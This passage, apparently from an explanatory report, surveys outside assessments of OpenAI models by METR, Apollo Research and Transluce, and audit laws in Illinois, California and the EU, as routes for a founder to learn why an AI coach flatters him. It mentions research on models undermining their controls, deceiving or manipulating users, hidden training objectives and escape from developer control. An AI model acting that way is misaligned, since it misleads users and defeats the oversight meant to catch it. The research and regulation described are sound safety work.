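METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. An operator's system prompt and a founder's conversations would probably count as customer data. It may therefore be well placed to look for an objective that training left in Claude, but not to find out what one company told Claude to do in its own product.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Two of their projects are close to the founder's question.

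Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December 2026, and access to a handful of models, their unedited chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

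Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the project's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to do this. An answer would bear directly on hidden objectives, though of a far more serious kind than keeping a founder chatting.

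*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample earlier checkpoints of the model. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared in training, which users could not learn from conversations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", and critics argue that these terms fall short of it. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards exist yet for such assessments and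 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

Access to staff could matter a great deal because someone who worked on a reward signal may remember why the team added it, which no transcript would show. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors can't publish what they learn from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

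OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. If they show that a model tends to manipulate people, or that the company's tests would miss this tendency, the founder could reasonably give more weight to training as the cause. The assessments won't cover the instructions in a particular coaching app.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest among American states in requiring outside audits, through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The earlier California and New York laws contain no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois law, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level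 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The audits check whether a company follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the definition covers mass casualties or property damage through help with weapons, autonomous attacks or a model's escape from its developer's control. A flattering business coach falls far outside this definition. An auditor might look at hidden objectives if the company's plan treats them as a possible cause of loss of control, but would have no duty to explain an ordinary product's behaviour. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the founder couldn't sue under it.

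California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports. An earlier version applied its minimum standards to audits under any state statute, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025). The registry may help someone who wants an audit find a credible auditor, but it doesn't give users the right to an audit. SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day, sets out how independent organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither bill, as these summaries describe them, requires an operator to show its system prompt to users.

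The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the founder's complaint. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to talk founders into a ruinous investment might qualify, but mild encouragement probably wouldn't. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these provisions entitles the founder to read the coach's instructions, and without those instructions it would be hard to show that the manipulation was purposeful.
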